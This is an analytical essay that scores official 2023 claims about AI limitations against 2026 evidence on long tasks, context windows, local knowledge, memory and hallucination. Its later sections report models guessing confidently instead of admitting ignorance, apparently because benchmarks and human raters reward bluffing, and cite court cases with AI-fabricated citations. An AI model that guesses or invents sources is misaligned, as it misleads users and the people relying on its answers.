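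AI companies have also published figures on their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report, in November, gave success rates. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

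Both announcements can be true, because "including" some tasks of a few days doesn't rule out failing at most of them. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, while METR's tasks suggest about a work week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

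Those ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, because METR had not measured them directly. Some research tasks are also impossible or turn out to be a bad idea halfway through, and if more than one in five are like this, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. The hours aren't comparable either, because METR times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's researchers already know the project. Three hours of an insider's work might take a newcomer a day or more. Even with generous allowances for all this, agents seem to manage considerably less on real research than their results on METR's tasks would suggest.

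### Long projects that a program can check

Agents have completed some enormous projects. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents did this in 24 days, directed by the company's staff. The agents also found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

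Without a checker, agents that got each step right 99.9% of the time would have almost no chance of producing a correct proof with 100,000 steps. They succeed because a proof checker rejects every invalid step, so they know immediately to try again. Almost no logical mistakes survive, and it hardly matters how many the agents make as long as they eventually finish the proof. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

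It is debatable whether these were long tasks in METR's sense. A big proof consists of many smaller results that different agents can prove at the same time, so the project somewhat resembles the thousand separate maths problems. But the pieces have to fit together, and a badly chosen definition can cause trouble hundreds of pages later. The UK government had also named dividing the work as one remedy, so it would be odd to disqualify a success for using it.

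Software can offer a similar advantage. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. The original program shows what the copy should do, so an agent can keep comparing the two and fixing the copy until they match.

In February 2026, in the second full edition of the international report, Bengio and colleagues still listed projects lasting several days among the things AI could not do. This was reasonable, because their evidence ended in December 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Judging by the projects above, the statement stayed true for about two months for software with a reference copy and seven for formal proofs. For research and office work without an automatic check, it was still accurate for most attempts at the end of 2026.

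### Automating cyberattacks

Bengio's statement about cyberattacks describes the evidence and not the models, so one substantial finding is enough to overturn it.

AISI, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, later measured cyber ability by the length of task a model could complete without help, much as METR does for software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. That was substantial evidence of growing automation, though such tests usually leave out the defenders who would try to stop a real attack.

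OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went much further, since that level is about as close as a company's rules are likely to come to describing the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks. OpenAI was judging its own model, and the rating describes only what the model could do. Even so, it is now unreasonable to claim that no substantial evidence exists.

### The verdicts

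| Claim | As worded | Underlying problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step work (UK government, House of Lords) | Narrowed | Narrowed, narrowly |
| Longer sequences of actions (AISI, outside the totals) | Overcome | Same as above |
| Cyberattacks (Bengio) | Overcome | Narrowed |

METR's tasks are the best test of the UK government's wording, since they resemble the agent tests it cited and now cover models from GPT-4 onwards. The curve fitted to estimate a model's time horizon also gives a failure rate for tasks of any fixed length. If the curves for GPT-4 and Mythos are both as steep as the reported horizons for Mythos imply, GPT-4 would fail about 92% of one-hour tasks and Mythos about 9%. The failure rate would then have halved 3.4 times in the 31 months from October 2023 to May 2026, when METR published the result, which gives an error-halving time of about nine months. With the flatter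 curve of Opus 4.5, the halving time would be 13 months.

A failure rate of 9% is above the 5% threshold for "overcome", though newer models may already be below it. "Cannot self-correct" is clearly no longer true, because models now finish long debugging tasks, which requires correcting mistakes. Loops are harder to score because nobody seems to have published how often they occur, though early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained of them in November 2026. The Lords committee correctly forecast that models would probably improve at complex tasks by early 2027, and the improvement came well before then.

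AISI reported that the five models it tested could not carry out long, multi-step work. Later agents have repeatedly carried out much longer sequences of steps, so the limitation as AISI worded it did not persist.

The underlying problem is whether agents stay effective through long work when no program checks the steps, and the verdict on it could easily have been "persisted" rather than "narrowed". Failures on the *Remote Labor Index* fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, but Fable 5.2 would have needed a score of about 51% to halve them. The case for "narrowed" rests on the other condition in the scoring rules, that failures have moved to harder cases. In 2023 agents could not reliably list ten news articles, while in 2026 they fail at a client's design brief or an original piece of research. A reader who gives more weight to the failure rate than to the difficulty of the work would score it "persisted".

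For cyberattacks, the underlying problem is whether AI can complete a sophisticated attack on a defended target without expert help. "Narrowed" is a cautious verdict because the public evidence consists of controlled tests and a developer's own classification, neither of which gives a failure rate against real defenders. If the verdict is wrong, it more likely understates AI's progress than overstates it.

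## Scoring the claims about context: length, local knowledge and memory

The UK government said models were unreliable on long tasks partly because of their "restricted context length", meaning that they could read too little at once. It also said they lacked "specific context", meaning knowledge of a particular company, project or body of code. These are different problems, because a larger context window lets a model read more of a company's documents but doesn't give it knowledge that the company never wrote down.

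Models also lost what they had worked out during a job when the session ended. The 2023 paper didn't list this as a limitation, but the UK government proposed giving AI "a source of long-term memory" to remedy poor coherence, which implies that AI didn't have one. Because the claim is only implied, it has no row in the table of claims, and its verdicts don't count toward the totals. The House of Lords committee thought some improvement in memory was highly likely by early 2027.

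### From a thousand tokens to a million

GPT-2's context window held 1,024 tokens in 2019, or about 770 words. GPT-4's standard window held 8,192 tokens in March 2023, or roughly 6,000 words, though Anthropic's Claude 2 accepted 100,000 tokens by that summer. The limitation named in the British paper therefore applied to some leading models much more than to others. In February 2024, four months after the paper, Google previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of a million tokens.

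The context windows of leading models have hardly grown beyond that since. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered developers a million-token window with GPT-4.1, went back to a much smaller one with GPT-5.2, and returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists a million for that model, and EconoTimes (2026), citing a cloud company's catalogue, reports the same for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven fairly long novels.

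The amount of computation required is probably one reason growth stopped there. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so a text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs. Going from 8,000 tokens to a million makes the text 125 times longer and raises the number of pairs from 32 million to 500 billion, an increase of about 15,600 times.

Total computation grows more slowly than the number of token pairs. Much of a transformer's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and this part makes up most of the total for short texts. Developers also use versions of attention that skip many of the pairs. But for very long texts, processing the pairs takes up most of the computation, and the model has to store intermediate results for every token until it finishes its answer.

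Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so a customer who fills the context window pays about $8 for the input alone. An agent that reads a full window before each of 100 steps would cost about $800 at that rate. Caching, which saves the calculations for unchanged text, makes this much cheaper. OpenAI, for example, charges $1 instead of $10 per million tokens for cached text with Astra. Even so, AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* notes that requests above roughly 272,000 tokens cost more per token. Customers who can find the relevant pages therefore have a good reason to send only those.

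### Accepting a long text and using it

The simplest test of whether a model uses a long text is to hide one odd sentence in it (the needle) and ask for that sentence. Models now do this easily. According to CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and Gemini 3 scored 99% with a million tokens. But this is easier than finding the passage that matters in a real document, because the needle stands out and the real passage often looks much like the text around it.

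A harder test, MRCR, hides several needles that resemble one another. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, and then has to reproduce one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model has to find all the tapir poems, tell them apart and keep track of their order. A program measures how closely each reply matches the original, and the score is the average match rather than a count of right answers.

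The table gives scores for the version with eight needles, taken from *Long Context Benchmarks*, CodingFleet, AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The OpenAI models' scores are for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, and the other models' scores are for texts of a million tokens, which are slightly harder.

| Model | Eight-needle score near a million tokens | Source |
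| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

In early 2026, the size of a model's context window was a poor guide to how much text it could use. Among the several models that advertised a million-token window, the best scored about four times as high as the worst. Some newer models were also worse than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at using long contexts.

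Length itself still lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score considerably. The model scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but 18 points less on texts twice as long. Astra scored 100% on the shorter texts and lost less than four points on the longer ones. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long context.

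Finding a passage is only part of using a text, though. To tell whether two contracts conflict, a lawyer may need a clause in one, a definition in the other, and an amendment that changed the definition. GraphWalks tests something like this. The prompt is a very long list of links between points in a network. The easier question asks which points link directly to a given point. The harder one asks which points can be reached in a certain number of steps, so the model has to use the result of each lookup to do the next.

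The scores combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. Agentpedia, citing an Anthropic system card of June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier question with a million tokens of context. On the harder question, its score fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 could therefore still do a single look-up almost perfectly at a million tokens, but both models became less accurate at chains of look-ups as the context grew.

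The verdict on the length claim, as worded, is **overcome**. The British paper's example of long work was writing a novel. A novel of 100,000 words fills about an eighth of Astra's window, and Astra makes few mistakes with texts several times as long. Neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 could accept the longer texts in MRCR, so the failure rate fell from 100% in October 2023 to 3.7% in September 2026. That gives an error-halving time of a little over seven months, but this is only a rough guide because the starting rate is so high and most of the improvement came in 2026.

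Models can't make full use of everything a job involves, but this underlying problem has **narrowed**. Mythos 5 still lost a fifth of the marks on chained look-ups at full length, and agents fill even a million-token window during long programming sessions. The harder GraphWalks scores are from June, so a newer model may already score above the 95% threshold. Chained questions about real contracts or medical records would be better evidence than either test.

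### The line of code nobody could explain

On local knowledge, the UK government wrote that models lacked the specific context of a job and "cannot learn it from the available data". It cited no test, and a benchmark could hardly provide one, because questions that anyone can download don't test local knowledge. The best evidence comes from people working on projects they know well.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of this kind for METR between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, the programmer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip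 then decided whether AI was allowed. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In this study, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had sped them up. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown is probably real but its size is uncertain. Outside experts were no more accurate than the programmers. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers by 38%.

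Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The programmers overestimated the tools and so probably used them too much.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little to help them with.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
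- The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

One programmer said the model behaved like a new contributor to the project. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model didn't know about the case, and the programmer found such things very hard to explain to it.

The trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from missing knowledge. The evidence for that cause is what programmers said, and the groups were too small to separate one cause from another. The slowdown was larger on tasks at which the programmers considered themselves expert, which fits the explanation that the AI lacked what they knew. But experts need less help, so the same pattern would appear even if the AI knew the project fairly well.

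### METR's later attempts

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an average time saving of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

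METR rightly considers these figures very weak evidence. By late 2025 many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger.

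Other methods give much larger estimates. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, but they cover only tasks that staff had chosen to use the agent for.

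METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's own staff, who know how badly the programmers in the first trial misjudged themselves, reported the smallest gains of any group.

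### Agents inside companies

A company's private code is a reasonable place to look for the effects of missing local knowledge, because much of what matters there isn't on the public internet. In July, METR (2026) examined Anthropic, where contributors' average code output had risen eightfold. That doesn't make research eight times as fast, since researchers also spend time on things other than code. In the simplest version of METR's model, if AI multiplies hourly coding output by g and coding was a share β of the work, the overall gain is

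U = g^β

With g at 8, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding would gain a factor of 2.8, and one who spent a quarter would gain 1.7. Either way, agents can evidently produce a lot of code inside a private project despite lacking local knowledge.

Ordinary companies had seen less change by the start of the year. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, found that pull requests (changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review) rose by only 10–15% between November 2024 and February 2026. People who used AI daily completed 2.4 a week and non-users 1.5, but that may be because keener programmers use more AI. The totals also don't show whether missing knowledge or slow reviewers held the agents back.

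Some individual jobs are far more impressive. The payment company Stripe had Claude Fable 5 update a code base of 50 million lines, and The Decoder reports that the model finished in a day what would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester's migration of 680,000 lines in less than a day. Migrations suit agents because the same few rules apply throughout and nearly everything the agent needs to know is in the code. They are good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar code base from the available data, which the UK government had said it couldn't, but poor evidence of whether it can recognise code that has to stay for reasons nobody recorded.

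### Search, connectors and questions

Neither of those jobs depended on fitting all the code into the context window. At roughly ten tokens a line, Stripe's code comes to 500 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 500 times. An average project in the METR trial would fill it about eleven times, so an agent has to find the parts it needs.

The usual method is *retrieval*. Software cuts a firm's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and copies them into the context window. Agents can also search for themselves, opening a file and following a reference in it to another. *Connectors* extend this to email, calendars and databases, subject to the user's permissions. Search can also reduce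 false statements, but that is a separate claim.

The UK government had listed this remedy first, as "access to additional private data sources", and it seems to have worked better than the alternatives. The government also suggested fine-tuning models on a firm's data. CometAPI's *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra* lists web search and file search among Astra's tools but says that the model doesn't support fine-tuning.

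An agent can't search for knowledge that nobody wrote down, so it has to ask. OpenAI says Astra fills in routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and can keep working on other parts of a programming job while it waits. How much the agent learns this way depends on whom it asks. In Anthropic's analysis of seven months of Claude Code use, sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject, though experts did only a little better than users with moderate expertise.

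As worded, the claim about local knowledge has **narrowed**. In 2023 a model typically had no information about a firm beyond what the user pasted in. Search and connectors now mostly confine the failure to information that nobody recorded or that the agent has no permission to read.

The underlying problem, that a generally able newcomer is less useful than someone who knows the place, is **unscorable** on present evidence. No study compares early and late models on tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, and METR's trials don't separate this cause from several others. Programmers in the first trial were 19% slower with AI as a group, while those who returned for the next trial were 18% faster, which hints at a score of "narrowed". I expect a proper test to confirm that score, but the change could equally have come from models that write better code and know no more about the project.

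### Why the weights stay fixed

A person who solves a problem at work usually remembers the solution the next day, but a language model's weights don't change with use. Astra's training data ended on 30 April 2026 and OpenAI released it on 3 September, so it was already four months out of date at launch, and using it doesn't bring it up to date.

Developers could in principle keep training a model on its users' work, but there are good reasons not to. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so training on new material can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Customers also share one set of weights, so if the model learned from one firm's files, another firm might be able to extract their contents. Running a separate copy for every firm would be expensive. Safety testing would also be harder, because the model in use would no longer be the one the developer had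 tested. A summary of OpenAI's data handling, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), notes that the company doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

Storing a fact in the weights may not be the best way to make it useful, since in the reversal experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash handled facts in its prompt far better than facts from its training.

### Notes instead of learning

External memory takes advantage of this. The model writes short notes to a file while it works. In a later session, software puts the notes into the context window, or the model searches them. The weights don't change, so deleting the file erases the memory. People can also read and correct the notes, which nobody can do with weights.

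The weakness is that the model has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Each time a long programming session filled the context window, earlier systems replaced the older material with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed, in which case the agent might well try it again. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can instead keep notes as it works and search its earlier context windows, so it can recover a test result that it did not note. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option in September and planned to make it the default within weeks.

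In a 2026 test, Anthropic had its models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players get further as they learn which cards work together. Access to a file of notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Both models had the same kind of file, so Fable must have written better notes or made better use of them.

The other result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software. It scored 99.9% with the same weights when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Willison notes that the second run also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so within a single game it now learns about as efficiently as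 people do.

If the claim is that AI has no source of long-term memory, the verdict is **overcome**. Files of notes count as long-term memory because the UK government itself suggested that better scaffolds could improve it. A reader who counts only changes to the model's weights would score the claim "persisted", since little has changed by that definition since 2023.

The underlying problem is that models don't get better at a job by doing it. **Narrowed** seems the right score, with low confidence. Astra learns a new game quickly, and Fable 5 benefits from its own notes in another, but an employee learns from hundreds of small corrections over months, and neither game lasts that long. A firm could test this fairly cheaply by giving an agent similar tasks in its first week and after three months, then repeating the later tasks with its notes deleted. If the notes made no difference, "persisted"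 would be the better score.

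## Scoring the claim that models state falsehoods

Officials named false statements more often than any other limitation. The UK government said that models "regularly produce plausible yet incorrect answers", and the House of Lords committee and Bengio's interim report described much the same problem. But models state falsehoods for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

When a model lacks a fact, it does little harm if its answer makes that clear, but it may guess instead. It may also support an answer with a court case or journal article that doesn't exist, or misreport the right text even when that text is in its context window.

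### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best open models, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three invented a title, and none got the year right.

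The explanation by Kalai and colleagues begins with pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others they haven't seen. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

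The more general result compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone uses the model to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V ÷ E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is two (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V ÷ E is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies of what it predicts. If δ is small, a model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements will therefore write false ones at least 19% of the time.

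Pre-training tends to make δ small, but later training can change that, so the result doesn't mean every model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those can handle, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong.

Developers have had years of post-training to teach their models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that they haven't done so because of how the field scores its tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

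A penalty for mistakes changes when it is best to answer a question. The table shows the average score for answering, and "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

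Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer, even with a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should answer at 80% but not at 60%. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty has to be t ÷ (1 − t). That is nine points for t = 0.9 and three for t = 0.75 (the paper prints two, apparently by mistake).

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers can rank a model higher for guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the rest. The model that declines the other 40 scores 60. The model that guesses on all 40 gets four right on average and scores 64, with 36 false answers. If each false answer subtracted one point, the guessing model would score 28 and the other would still score 60.

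Kalai and colleagues conclude that more hallucination tests won't help much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose that existing benchmarks penalise errors, as some school exams do, and state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Replies to the argument

Some researchers think the cause is more basic than how answers are marked. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof rules out a model that always answers correctly, but not one that declines to answer when it should.

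Another reply is that post-training, like benchmarks, rewards bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that using language models as graders makes this worse. If that is right, changing the benchmarks would still be worth doing, but it would leave this second reward in place.

A penalty also helps only if the model can distinguish guesses from well-supported answers. The evidence that models can do this is fairly encouraging. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work in which larger models estimated reasonably well how likely their answers were to be correct on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, which suggests that later training made its confidence less reliable.

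People sometimes want a guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, notes that an attempt that might not work is useful in coding because the programmer can run it to check. A penalty for wrong answers that suits medical questions would make a programming assistant decline to attempt too many tasks.

The best evidence on Kalai and colleagues' incentive argument may be what developers did after the paper was published. Three of the four people who wrote it worked at OpenAI, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released the following year, guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in one test, so understanding the cause was evidently not enough to fix the problem. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the same test was 51%, and its accuracy was four points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude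 Fable 5.1* (2026). A developer can therefore cut guessing sharply without making a model less knowledgeable, as their argument implies.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

That test is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

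The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which newspapers and developers often quote and which is easy to misunderstand. It isn't the share of all answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The formula excludes questions that the model answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A hallucination rate of 59% means it gave false answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a rate of 4% means it gave fewer than two.

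The table gives the rates for autumn 2026. The figures for the GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5, Argon and Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figure for Carbon at medium effort comes from the benchmark's page. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is only for comparison, since these models didn't all get 60% right.

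| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions, if 60 were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | fewer than 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | fewer than 2 |

Models of similar general ability differ more than tenfold here, which would be hard to explain if guessing were an unavoidable property of language models. Guessing seems to depend much more on choices that developers make, or fail to make, in post-training.

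GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is higher than its predecessor's 51%. In October, between the two results, Artificial Analysis removed questions from the benchmark that had become too easy. But the hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly, so removing easy ones should hardly change it. The increase is probably real, which would mean that this limitation can get worse from one release to the next.

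A low rate also does not prove that a model is good, since a useless model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%.

### Knowing more and guessing less

The number of false answers matters more to users than the hallucination rate. It can be calculated from two published figures, the percentage of right answers and the main score, because the main score is right answers minus wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and scored 67, so it got 12% wrong. The next table shows the same calculation for Artificial Analysis' earlier results, using the most accurate model on the benchmark at the time.

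| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026, harder questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

False answers fell from 40 to 12 per hundred in about a year, although the last model was tested on a harder set of questions. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 would have given 19 false answers per hundred with Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to guess, and 25 with its own tendency to guess but only Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge.

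Bengio's interim report said that experts disagreed about whether making models larger would be enough to make them accurate. These figures slightly support the view that it would, but the models also had better training data and post-training, and nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of size.

Whether Fable 5.2 is more trustworthy than a more cautious model depends on how serious a mistake would be, which differs between settling a pub bet and dispensing medicine. If each mistake loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67, while a hypothetical cautious model that gets 60 questions right and two wrong, and declines the rest, scores 58. With a three-point penalty, the cautious model leads by 54 to 43. The two tie at a penalty of 1.9 points, at which answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than about 66% confident.

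The benchmark is less vulnerable to contamination than most. Artificial Analysis published some of the questions and kept the others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points. But the questions are deliberately hard, so the 12% figure for Fable 5.2 does not mean that it is wrong that often in ordinary conversation.

Developers' own figures are usually much lower. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate on launch day. The first version of the announcement gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the version the public read gave 2% and 9.4%. The edit increased Astra's apparent advantage from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate for the models customers would use, which may well be true. But Astra's rate more than halved on launch day, so it is weak evidence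 for a verdict. It also can't be compared with Artificial Analysis' 51% for the same model, because OpenAI's rate presumably counts false statements among all statements, including easy ones.

### Misreporting a text

A model can summarise a document without other information about the subject, because the document contains the facts. Researchers call invented details in such summaries *grounded* hallucinations, and the best-known test for them is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells search software. Each model summarises short texts, and a second model, trained for the purpose, checks each summary for claims that the text doesn't support.

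The lowest rate in 2025 was about 0.6%, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. It was achieved by Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, which is not a leading model, so the result shows what is possible rather than what most people were using. The automatic checker also makes mistakes, and at rates below 1% those could easily matter as much as the model's.

A model can stay faithful to a short news item more easily than to a large set of legal documents. GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score shows that a leading model can now copy accurately from very long material, but interpreting that material is a different task. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, and its graders check each finished document against the sources. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material fabrication.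 That rule is much closer to what a law firm would demand than an average score over short summaries.

Reasoning helps with some errors of this type. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The prompt contained the necessary information both times, but V3 processes text as tokens that each cover several letters.

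### Invented cases in court

According to Bengio's interim report, models "commonly generate non-existent citations". Most of the public evidence for this comes from courts, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every cited case.

By June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) also describes a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

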